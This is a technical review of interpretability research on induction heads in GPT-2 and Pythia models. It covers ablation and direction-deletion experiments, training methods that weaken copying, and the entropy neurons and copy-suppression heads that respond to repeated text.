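Wang ablated each set of heads by replacing $z_t$ with its average over repeated blocks. As controls, Wang ablated five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. To check for general damage, Wang also measured the loss on 32 passages of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, using averages computed on that text instead.

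| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Gain destroyed | Gain destroyed by controls (median, highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5%, 1.4% |
| Community without L4H11 or the top five | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6%, 36.1% |
| Community without the top five | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8%, 3.5% |
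| All 30 heads of the community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9%, 4.9% |

The top five heads matter for copying. Ablating them removes over 40 times as much of the gain as ablating whichever of their five control sets has the largest effect. The loss on ordinary text rises by only 0.09 nats.

The result for the 24 other heads is less clear, because switching off one of their control sets did more damage than switching off the heads themselves. That control set may have included some of the induction heads, which presumably weren't excluded from these controls. With only five controls for each set of heads, one unusual draw can greatly change the highest value, though not the median.

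The losses on each block show that the gain shrinks because copying fails. When the whole community is ablated, GPT-2 small's loss on the first block hardly changes, going from 12.61 to 12.41 nats, but its loss on the second block rises from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, so the model predicts the repeated block almost as badly as the first.

Ablating only the top five heads raises the second-block loss to 7.65 nats. The geometric mean probability of the right token falls from 81 per cent to about one in 2,100. The ablated model's loss is higher than the 4.85 nats it could reach by ignoring token order, so the remaining 39 per cent of the gain could come largely from making every token in the first block somewhat more likely. It therefore doesn't mean that GPT-2 small still copies 39 per cent of the tokens.

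### Copying survives in GPT-2 medium and large

Wang repeated the experiment on the larger models. The table gives the loss in nats on the first block, then on the second.

| Condition | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12.61 / 0.21 | 12.60 / 0.20 | 12.56 / 0.24 |
| Top five heads ablated | 12.51 / 7.65 | 12.44 / 0.62 | 12.46 / 0.59 |
| Community ablated, except the top heads | 12.42 / 9.06 | 12.54 / 9.48 | 14.84 / 15.09 |
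| Whole community ablated | 12.41 / 11.76 | 12.52 / 11.70 | 14.73 / 15.77 |

In GPT-2 medium and large, the second-block loss stays near 0.6 nats without the top five heads, far below 4.85 nats, so these models must still be using the order of the tokens. But the effect is larger than it looks from the shares of 4.7 and 3.6 per cent. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on the second block triples, and the geometric-mean probability of the right token falls from 82 to 54 per cent. The shares look small because Wang divides the increase by a gain of more than 12 nats, most of which comes from raising the right token's probability from almost zero to a mediocre level. If GPT-2 medium had to write out the second copy itself, a drop of this size could easily end the copy early.

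Wang also found a community around the induction heads in GPT-2 medium. It contains 47 of the model's 384 heads, including all of the top five, and ablating it removes 93.4 per cent of the gain, compared with a median of 2.0 per cent for the controls. The 42 heads outside the top five account for 75.4 per cent on their own. So GPT-2 medium also relies on a minority of its heads for copying, but selecting heads by their attention to the right token doesn't identify a small set that is essential for it.

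The evidence from GPT-2 large is weaker. Its community has 184 heads, about a quarter of the model's heads, but includes only four of the top five heads. Ablating it removes 108.5 per cent of the gain, but also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats and the loss on the first block by 2.2 nats. Ablating random sets of 184 heads from outside the community removes a median of 23.9 per cent of the gain. Some of the lost copying must therefore be a side effect of general damage to the model.

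The top five heads do not always matter less in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, they are only 0.5 per cent of the 1,024 heads, but ablating them destroys 41.3 per cent of the gain. In Pythia-160m, which has as many heads as GPT-2 small, ablating the top five destroys 60.0 per cent. Wang also tested GPT-Neo-125M, but ablating random sets of 32 heads destroyed most of its gain, so its results are weak evidence about induction heads in particular.

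### Why the shares do not add up

In GPT-2 small, ablating the top five heads in the community destroys 60.8 per cent of the gain, and ablating the other 25 destroys 72.9 per cent. These add up to 133.7 per cent, much more than the 94.7 per cent destroyed by ablating all 30 together. The opposite happens when the 25 are split into L4H11 and the remaining 24. Ablating L4H11 destroys 1.9 per cent and ablating the 24 destroys 13.5 per cent, a total of 15.4 per cent, which is much less than the 72.9 per cent destroyed by ablating all 25 together.

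Both results make sense if heads can depend on each other or replace each other. If one previous-token head supplies one induction head, removing either stops the copying, so each accounts for 100 per cent of the gain and the shares add up to 200 per cent. If two previous-token heads write the same record, removing only one does nothing but removing both stops the copying, so their individual shares add up to zero although together they account for the whole gain.

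GPT-2 small appears to have both arrangements. The top five heads need information from earlier heads, some of which are probably among the other 25. Once those 25 are ablated, ablating the top five destroys only another 21.8 per cent of the gain, because they were already doing much less. L4H11 seems to have substitutes. Ablating it destroys 1.9 per cent of the gain when the rest of the model is intact, but another 59.4 per cent when the 24 other heads have already been ablated. L4H11 can therefore support most of the copying, even though ablating it alone has little effect.

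The same can be true of induction heads. In GPT-2 medium, the top five account for 4.7 per cent of the gain when everything else is intact, but 18.0 per cent when the other 42 heads in the community are switched off.

Shares can fail to add up even if no head depends on another or responds to its absence. Suppose that two heads each add 10 to the right token's logit, and the other 50,256 tokens have logits of 0. With both heads, the loss is

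$$\ln\left(1 + 50{,}256\, e^{-20}\right) \approx 0.0001$$

The loss on the repeated block is 1.19 nats with one head and 10.82 with neither. If the first-block loss is also 10.82, removing either head eliminates 11 per cent of the gain, and removing both eliminates all of it. Removing the first head raises the loss only slightly because the correct token's logit was far above the others.

The same arithmetic can make a whole set of heads look unimportant. If ten heads each add 3 to the right token's logit, removing five of them leaves a combined contribution of 15 and a loss of 0.015 nats. Those five heads supply half of the copying signal but account for about 0.1 per cent of the gain. This may partly explain the small shares in GPT-2 medium and large, where many heads could each contribute a little. The example ignores the possibility that other heads change what they write after an ablation.

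Ablating more heads doesn't always destroy more of the gain. In Pythia-160m, ablating all of the community except its top induction heads destroys 92.1 per cent, but ablating the whole community destroys only 86.2 per cent. About half of the difference comes from a higher loss on the first block, which raises the gain without improving copying.

### Switching off one head at a time

Huang's experiment shows that ranking heads by ablating each one separately can be misleading. Each prompt consisted of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and GPT-2 small had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, chose the five with the largest effects, and tested them on another 100 prompts.

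The five heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0, none of which is an induction head. On the second set of prompts, zeroing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 nats for random heads. A drop of 0.41 nats reduces the word's probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both sets of prompts, so chance can't explain the result.

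These heads seem to matter for much more than copying. Huang also tested them on simple addition, which GPT-2 small can't do, by measuring the probability it gave the right answer. Removing the five heads affected copying more than addition, but the gap wasn't clearly larger than it was for random heads. The difference was even weaker in a larger run with 500 prompts. Zero ablation may also exaggerate the importance of heads in the first layers, because it removes average outputs that every later layer depends on.

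Huang's list contains no induction heads, which is compatible with Wang's results because Wang ablated five of them together, whereas Huang always left at least four of those five intact. The intact model chose the right word 99.5 per cent of the time, so it could also lose some of the copying signal without making mistakes. Huang used log-probability to detect such losses, because accuracy changes only when another word overtakes the right one. But even log-probability only measures the effect of removing one head while all the others remain.

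## Can copying be weakened without switching off induction heads?

GPT-2 can lose most of its copying ability while every induction head is still running. Deleting two directions from the residual stream of GPT-2 small removes 92.3 per cent of the induction gain, and ablating 25 heads outside the top five removes 72.9 per cent. Both interventions harm ordinary predictions more than ablating the top five induction heads does. Researchers have also weakened copying by changing how a model is trained, but only in models other than GPT-2.

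### Removing the record of the previous token

Copying can be weakened by removing the record of the previous token that induction heads rely on. In GPT-2 small, ablating L4H11 alone is not enough, because it seems to have substitutes. Wang removed most of the gain from copying only by ablating L4H11 together with 24 other heads from its community, although this raised the loss on ordinary text by just 0.10 nats more than ablating those 24 alone.

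The large effect of ablating all 25 heads is the best evidence that GPT-2 small's induction heads fail without their input. But this ablation removes more than that input, because the 25 heads include L9H6 and L9H9, two name movers that come after the induction heads and themselves sometimes attend to the token to be copied. Ablating only the ten previous-token heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled would be a better test, but Wang did not do this.

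Removing the input also raises loss on ordinary text more than removing the top five induction heads does, by 0.31 nats instead of 0.09. Neurons that write into the induction heads are a less efficient target. Ablating the top 1,000 removes about a fifth of the gain and raises loss by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for random sets. In Pythia-160m, the same procedure removes 37.1 per cent of the gain but raises loss by 1.42 nats.

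Some of the extra damage probably occurs because previous-token heads have other uses. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that a model can also learn such heads for detokenization, which combines the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. For example, GPT-2 has to connect "aire" with the "Cl" before it to recognise the name "Claire".

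Şahin and colleagues also ablated previous-token heads in a 1-billion-parameter model that they had trained in the usual way. Ablating just the top two brought its accuracy at learning from examples in the prompt close to zero. We can't compare this directly with the small effect of ablating L4H11, because the model and task differ, but it shows that a model can depend heavily on very few previous-token heads.

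Ablating previous-token heads at fewer positions might reduce the side effects. Wang ablated them at every position, but the induction head only needs the record at B's position in the first copy. When Şahin and colleagues tested individual heads for copying, they ablated each head only at the last position so that the records at earlier positions stayed intact. The reverse experiment would ablate previous-token heads only in the first copy. This is easy with repeated blocks, but in ordinary text we don't know in advance which tokens will recur.

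### How to choose two directions from the weights

Wang's other intervention removes two directions from the residual stream, which the heads and neurons share, and leaves every head and neuron in place. Wang first found the directions that attention heads use most, then picked the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information.

Each head has four matrices that read from the stream or write to it. Let $X$ be one of them, arranged so that its columns are directions in the stream. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the share of the matrix's squared weight that lies along $v$ is

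$$C^2(X, v) = \frac{\lVert X^\top v \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

For a random direction in GPT-2 small, this share averages 1/768, or 0.13 per cent. Wang adds up the shares over the four matrices of all 144 heads, together with the token-embedding, position and unembedding matrices, which makes 579 matrices in total:

$$\sum_X C^2(X, v) = v^\top S\, v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

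Dividing by $\lVert X \rVert_F^2$ makes every matrix count equally, however large its entries are. The directions with the highest totals are the eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues, and Wang keeps the top ten. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because the eigenvalues decline smoothly.

From these ten, Wang picks the two directions with the highest ratio of position to token information:

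$$\mathrm{PosRatio}(v) = \frac{C^2(W_{\mathrm{pos}}, v)}{C^2(W_E, v)}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{pos}}$ contains GPT-2's position vectors and $W_E$ its token vectors. Suppose one direction carries 5 per cent of the position vectors' squared weight and 0.1 per cent of the token vectors', while another carries 5 per cent and 2 per cent. Their ratios are 50 and 2.5, so the first is the better one to delete. Wang reasons that copying depends on position, whereas deleting directions that carry token identity would harm all predictions. For GPT-2, the method selects directions using only the weights, so they aren't fitted to the copying test.

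The deletion is a projection. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, at right angles to each other, each stream vector $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - V V^\top x$$

The two numbers in $V^\top x$ measure how far $x$ extends along each direction. Multiplying by $V$ turns them back into a vector, which we then subtract from $x$. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and the single direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the part of $x$ along this direction is $(2, 2)$. Subtracting it leaves $(1, -1)$, which has no component in that direction.

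Wang applies the projection at the input of every layer and again before the unembedding. If the directions were deleted only once, later heads and MLPs could write along them again.

### Copying after the deletion

The table compares Wang's two directions with other pairs. Each cell gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats. Activation PCA (principal component analysis) finds the two directions along which stream vectors in the middle of the model vary most on ordinary text. The outlier coordinates are the two entries of the stream with the largest typical size. Positional PCA takes the two main directions of the position vectors. The random row gives the median of five draws.

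| Directions deleted | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's two directions | 92.3% / 1.6 | 82.5% / 3.4 | 81.8% / 1.3 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4% / 7.0 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 86.6% / 3.4 |
| Outlier coordinates | 57.5% / 4.2 | 71.2% / 5.1 | −19.0% / 1.8 |
| Positional PCA | 31.3% / 0.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 2.0% / 0.0 |
| Random | 0.2% / 0.1 | 1.3% / 0.1 | 0.1% / 0.0 |

In GPT-2 small, Wang's deletion raises the loss on the second block from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, but the loss on the first block only from 12.56 to 12.84. The model then predicts the repeated block worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would. In GPT-2 large, the second-block loss rises to 10.25 nats and the first-block loss hardly changes.

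Deleting the activation PCA directions destroys slightly more of the gain than deleting Wang's directions in GPT-2 medium and large, but it does more than twice as much damage to predictions on ordinary text in all three models. It also raises the first-block loss in GPT-2 small to 18.40 nats, so it harms predictions that don't involve copying. This may be partly because removing directions with so much variation makes everything else larger after layer normalisation.

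Deleting the outlier coordinates in GPT-2 large raises the first-block loss by 2.5 nats but the second-block loss by only 0.2 nats, so the −19.0 per cent figure does not mean that the model copies better.

Wang's directions differ from the main directions of the position vectors. In GPT-2 small, the planes spanned by the two sets of directions are at least 65 degrees apart. Deleting the main position directions also leaves copying almost intact in the larger models, with second-block losses of about 0.5 nats. This fits the earlier evidence that GPT-2 small's heads write a new positional signal into the residual stream instead of relying only on the original position vectors.

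### Is a cost of 1.6 nats selective?

A rise of 1.6 nats means GPT-2 small assigns the right token in ordinary text only a fifth as much probability as before, by geometric mean. Some of this rise is expected, since copying helps predict names and phrases that recur. But ablating Wang's community of 30 heads removes even more of the gain, 94.7 per cent, and raises the loss by only 0.51 nats. Lost copying therefore probably accounts for no more than about a third of the 1.6 nats, and the rest is damage to other abilities.

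The small change in the first-block loss does not contradict this, because random tokens do not test a model's knowledge of grammar, topics or facts.

The comparison with random directions is also lenient, because most random directions have little effect on the model, whereas Wang chose from the ten that its heads use most. Other pairs from the same ten would be a fairer control. Wang tried one such pair in Pythia-160m, the two directions with the largest eigenvalues. Deleting them removed 46 per cent of the gain, compared with 95.8 per cent for the pair chosen by position. This supports the use of the ratio, but Wang reports no equivalent test for GPT-2.

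So the deletion is more selective than removing the activation PCA directions, but it also affects more than copying. It looks better in GPT-2 large, where it raises the loss by 1.3 nats, compared with 4.8 nats for ablating the community of 184 heads. In GPT-2 medium, it raises the loss by 3.4 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of 30. In the three Pythia models, it raises the loss by between 8.1 and 9.7 nats, which leaves them nearly useless as language models.

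We also can't tell from this experiment which heads fail. The projection applies at every layer, so it could stop previous-token heads from attending to the previous position, disrupt the induction heads directly, or both. Starting the projection at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, after L4H11 has written its record, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Leaving out the examples that build induction heads

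Copying can also be weakened during training, before the heads have fully formed. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that contribute most to an induction head. They scored each example $z$ with an influence function:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $f$ measures how much, on repeated random text, the head directly raises the logit of the token to be copied. The gradients are taken only with respect to the head's own weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. Giving the example slightly more weight in training would change the head's weights in proportion to $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The dot product of this change with $\nabla f$ estimates how the head's copying would change. A positive score means the example helps build the head.

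Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, saving frequent snapshots while the heads were forming. For head L3H3 in the smallest model, they scored the influence of about a million examples. The top tenth accounted for up to half of the total. Many of these contained repetitive LaTeX, XML or code, and some were meaningless repeated strings such as "Aczg".

They then retrained the models while ignoring the gradients from roughly the most influential tenth of the examples. Induction heads formed later or more weakly, whereas ignoring the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Adding extra copies of the influential examples made the heads form sooner. They got similar results for previous-token heads.

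The effect faded with further training, and the heads reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed influential examples or added more. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the examples in part of the training run. Repetition is so common in text that leaving out the most repetitive examples slows their development but does not prevent it.

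In the 14-million-parameter model, the same heads remained induction heads after the training data changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 and it stopped acting as an induction head, while other heads seemed to take over its role. Chen and colleagues describe this as a preliminary observation. Because other heads may compensate, a fall in one head's score is not enough to show that the whole model copies less.

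It is unclear whether leaving out these examples harms the model. Chen and colleagues checked general language modelling and factual recall only for models with added examples, where they found no noticeable harm.

### Withholding the training signal for copying

Şahin and colleagues developed Hapax, a training method that lets the model read every token as context but leaves some predictions out of the training loss. It ignores the loss on a token if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair earlier in the context. In the sequence "A B C A B D", the loss on the second B doesn't count because "A B" has already occurred. The loss on D counts because "B D" is new.

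The researchers trained the Hapax model, which has 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads, on 41.7 billion tokens, of which the method masked 31.7 per cent. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model in the usual way. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's.

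A stricter version also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It masked 52.5 per cent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 89 per cent.

A control showed that the choice of masked tokens matters more than their number. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model, 93.5 per cent for a model with the same number of tokens masked at random, and 13.3 per cent for the Hapax model. The gap was smaller by the end of training, so some copying seems to have returned even though the model was never directly trained to copy.

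The method probably discourages copying as well as removing the incentive for it. When a token has occurred before, the prediction after it counts toward the loss only if the next token has not followed it before. In "A B C A B D", copying would predict C after the second B, but the right answer is D. Simple one-token copying is therefore always wrong on the predictions after repeated tokens that still count.

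The heads fit this explanation. In the ordinary model, 12 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the Hapax model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, two lowered the probability of the right token in the ordinary model, compared with six in the Hapax model, where these six work against copying even though they attend to the right place.

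Some prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took a model with random weights and replaced one layer's output with the output of the same layer in a partly trained model, where that layer had a previous-token head. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This small increase shows that information about the previous token can produce a slight induction pattern even in untrained heads.

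Hapax masking raises the overall loss considerably, but mainly on tokens that the model could have copied. After 5,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.76 nats for the Hapax model, 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model trained with random masking. If the whole 1.09-nat difference between the Hapax and ordinary models came from the 31.7 per cent of tokens that Hapax masks, the loss on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats higher on average.

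At positions where copying could not help, the Hapax model had a lower loss than the ordinary one. It had learned to avoid tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which is always right at these positions, so the lower loss doesn't necessarily reflect a better understanding of the text.

Accuracy fell sharply on tasks that require copying an answer from the prompt, for example from 94.9 to 19.1 per cent on picking the first of three words. On 34 tasks that mostly require producing something new, such as naming a country's capital, average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6.

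### Two training methods that failed

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding a penalty to the loss whenever heads showed the usual induction pattern. When they measured the pattern on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but still copied ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random tokens.

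It did this by attending one position further along, so in "A B C … A" a head would attend to C instead of B. Because B comes just before C, the residual stream at C's position can also contain a record of B, and a head could presumably still read the right token from there. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped copying.

In the other attempt, researchers reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way developed three times as many induction heads as one trained normally. When the researchers also reset the optimizer's record of past gradients for those heads, training stalled and scores rose in every head. As long as copying helps predict the training text, removing individual induction heads seems to make the model form others.

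### Copying removed, cost and reversibility

The table includes the ablation of the top five induction heads for comparison. The figures in the last two rows come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Intervention | Model | Copying removed | Rise in loss on text | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the top five induction heads | GPT-2 small | 60.8% of gain | 0.09 nats | No |
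| Ablating L4H11 | GPT-2 small | 1.9% of gain | 0.03 nats | No |
| Ablating 25 heads outside the top five | GPT-2 small | 72.9% of gain | 0.31 nats | No |
| Deleting two directions | GPT-2 small | 92.3% of gain | 1.6 nats | No |
| Leaving out influential examples | Pythia, 14 to 160 million parameters | Delayed, then recovers | Not measured | Yes |
| Hapax training | New model, 1 billion parameters | 66% of accuracy | 1.09 nats after 5,000 steps | Yes |

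The interventions on GPT-2 are easy to reverse because they only change a calculation while the model runs. A researcher can switch them off for the next prompt, or even the next token. A researcher could also make the deletion partial by subtracting only a fraction of $V V^\top x$, although Wang tested only full deletion.

The effects of training are harder to undo, since the missing heads can't simply be switched back on. But they may also be hard to preserve. The recovery Chen and colleagues observed suggests that weakened copying would recover if the model were trained again on ordinary text with the usual loss.

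Both training studies tried to prevent copying from developing in Pythia-style models trained from scratch, which handle position differently from GPT-2. The released GPT-2 already has strong induction heads, so weakening them would mean training it further, for example with the Hapax loss. Because this loss penalises copying, it might make the existing induction heads suppress repeated tokens instead of removing the heads.

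## What do later layers do with the induction signal, and what changes without it?

An induction head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied, but later heads and neurons can also read that output and change what they write. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, so at least four later layers can respond to each of them. Researchers have studied this response in last-layer neurons that make the model less confident, in heads that lower the logits of copied tokens, and in a circuit for choosing between two names.

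### The direct path to the logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* measured each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in repeated random blocks, excluding effects through later layers. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 were among the 20 largest contributors out of 144 heads. Most name movers and backup name movers, in layers 9 to 11, also wrote in the direction of the correct token.

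The induction heads therefore share the last step of copying with later heads, which may depend on them. For example, if an induction head added 2 to the right token's logit directly and also caused a name mover to attend to that token and add another 3, its direct effect would be 2, but ablating it would lower the logit by 5. When Wang ablates the top five heads, the outputs of later layers can change too, so the 60.8 per cent of the induction gain that this removes includes both direct and indirect effects.

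Induction heads have small direct effects on ordinary text, on average. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) removed the direct effect of one head at a time on web text. The loss rose by less than 0.05 for every head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10, but by more than 0.05 for 10 of the 12 heads in layer 10. The effects of induction heads could still be large at the few positions where a phrase recurs.

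The weights suggest which later components could read the output of the induction heads. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, the strongest connections between heads tend to run from heads in layers 2–6 to heads one to three layers later. The induction heads L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 are among these earlier layers, but the map shows only possible connections.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 if one token gets all the probability and 10.82 nats if GPT-2 spreads it evenly over its vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examined six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Their output vectors are large but lie almost entirely in about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps vectors in those few dimensions to nearly zero.

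These neurons add a large vector in the ignored dimensions, which makes the residual stream longer, so the final layer normalisation shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Suppose the neuron adds a vector three-quarters as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. The stream becomes $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long, and every logit falls to 80 per cent of its value. If the top token had a logit of 15 and all the others had 0, its probability falls from 98 to 76 per cent, but it is still the top token.

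To test this, the researchers removed each neuron's variation while keeping the normalisation divisor fixed. About 80 per cent of the neurons' usual effect on the loss disappeared. In a separate test on GPT-2 medium, reported in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the model's top three entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss.

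When 100-token passages of web text occurred twice, four of the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small changed their activation substantially in the second copy. Neuron 2378 had the largest effect. Stopping it from rising above its average level in the first copy lowered the output's entropy by up to 70 per cent, so GPT-2 would be much more confident on repeated text without this neuron. Holding neurons 584 and 2123 at their first-copy levels had the opposite effect, raising entropy slightly.

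The effect also occurs in natural text, but it is weaker. In 1,000 web passages where a six-token phrase occurred twice, preventing neuron 2378's activation from rising above its usual level lowered entropy by up to 20 per cent.

Lower confidence can be useful because copying is sometimes wrong. In the example above, shrinking the logits raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.27 nats if the top token is right. If it is wrong and the right token has a logit of 8, the loss falls from 7.0 to 5.9 nats. With these numbers, shrinking the logits lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. On web text, neuron 2378 likewise slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but reduces the largest losses on wrong ones.

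### A signal that text is repeating

To test whether induction heads drive these neurons, the researchers forced L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 to attend only to BOS. Doing this to L5H1 alone reduced neuron 2378's average activation in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Changing L5H5 or L6H9 alone did little, but changing them together with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Other heads in layers 5 and 6 that usually attend to BOS had little effect. Neurons 584, 2123 and 2910 also became much less active when L5H1 attended to BOS.

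The researchers then replaced L5H1's output at every position with its average output over the second copy. This vector is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about which token to copy. Yet neuron 2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8.

Forcing L5H1's attention onto BOS removes its whole response to the repetition and lowers the neuron's activation by about 5. Substituting the average removes only the part of the response that varies with position and lowers the activation by about 1. Most of L5H1's effect on the neuron therefore comes from the average, which seems to act as a general signal that the text is repeating.

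That signal alone is not enough to activate the neurons. Writing the same average output during the first copy had little effect on them. The researchers suggest that later components may also need a signal from duplicate-token heads, so the neurons would respond only when both signals are present, but the experiments did not test this.

Most of the signal also seems to reach the neurons indirectly. The researchers compared each component's direct contribution to a neuron on repeated text with its contribution when the first copy was replaced by unrelated text. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not especially strong. It was often negative, even for neurons that become more active on repeated text. L11H8 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 contributed strongly, so they may turn the induction heads' output into a signal that activates the neurons. The researchers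 measured the drop in activation by changing the heads, but this indirect route is inferred from the contributions.

Neuron 2870, the exception, receives a strong direct contribution from the induction heads and is most active during the first few tokens of a repeat. L5H1 raises its activation on those tokens but lowers it later. This pattern would make GPT-2's predictions less confident when there is little evidence that a repeat has begun. For instance, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" could introduce someone else.

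*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) calls the evidence for a link between induction heads and entropy neurons preliminary, and *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that this evidence covers only exact repetition. It is unclear whether entropy neurons respond the same way when a model uses information from its prompt without repeating a passage.

### Copy-suppression heads

Two late heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also make GPT-2 less confident about copying, but they lower the logits of particular tokens instead of shrinking all of them. McDougall and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" as the next token. L10H7 forms a query from this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

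An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas L10H7 attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict. On repeated text, both should attend to the same token. If the prompt is "A B … A", the induction heads raise B's logit, and L10H7 then attends to the earlier B and lowers that logit. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowered the correct token's logit more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

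The weights support this account. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated what L10H7's OV circuit would write if the head attended to that token. In 84.7 per cent of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". To test the QK circuit, they used the direction that raises a token's logit as the query and each token's early representation as a key. The matching token scored highest 95.7 per cent of the time.

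They also tested how much of the head's behavior this explains. On web text, they kept L10H7's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. To compare this with removing the head's direct effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

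$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9 per cent. A stricter measure, based on the absolute change in loss at each position, gave only 45 per cent. Copy suppression is therefore probably L10H7's main function, but the simple mechanism does not account for everything the head does.

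L10H7 raises the entropy of GPT-2's predictions and makes the model less overconfident. It improves predictions on average, although it makes them worse at almost as many positions as it makes them better. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers whether such heads mainly suppress false statements in the prompt, and suggests that L10H7 has a more general role. This would mean it also suppresses the copying of true statements.

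### Less copying leaves less to suppress

L10H7 should become less active when induction heads stop copying, because its query depends on what earlier layers predict. Suppose earlier heads add 10 to a copied token's logit and L10H7 removes 30 per cent of that, leaving 7. If an intervention halves the copying, the earlier heads add 5 and L10H7 removes 1.5, leaving 3.5. The logit falls by 3.5 instead of 5 because L10H7 removes 1.5 less than before.

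McDougall and colleagues measured this effect by ablating name movers in the indirect-object task, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Name movers normally copy "Mary", while two suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower its logit. With the name movers ablated, the suppression heads lowered the logit less, which accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads.

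Their experiment did not ablate induction heads, so it is only indirect evidence that the same effect occurs on repeated text. L10H7's attention also depends on more than the predicted token. When the researchers recalculated that attention using only the direction in the residual stream that raises each token's logit, they preserved 25 per cent of the head's effect. Suppression may therefore not fall in proportion to copying, although it does in the example.

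It is also unclear why GPT-2 develops these heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they might correct early heads that copy too readily, or reduce overconfidence more generally. They might also counteract a tendency to predict the current token again, which could arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

Research on other models shows that copying can develop before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked three Pythia models' performance on the indirect-object task during training. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 32 per cent at step 2,000, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text continued to fall during this period, so the model was still improving overall.

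The researchers identified heads that made the early models favor the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages shifted the preference towards the right name in all three models. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads supported the new name. This shows that the heads were copying a name, not just responding to repetition.

The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage. In the smallest model, it gave the second mention 0.9 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 and 85 per cent at step 3,000. Putting the head's final weights into the early model produced 35 per cent of the improvement the model eventually made. The same change produced 68 and 41 per cent in the two larger models.

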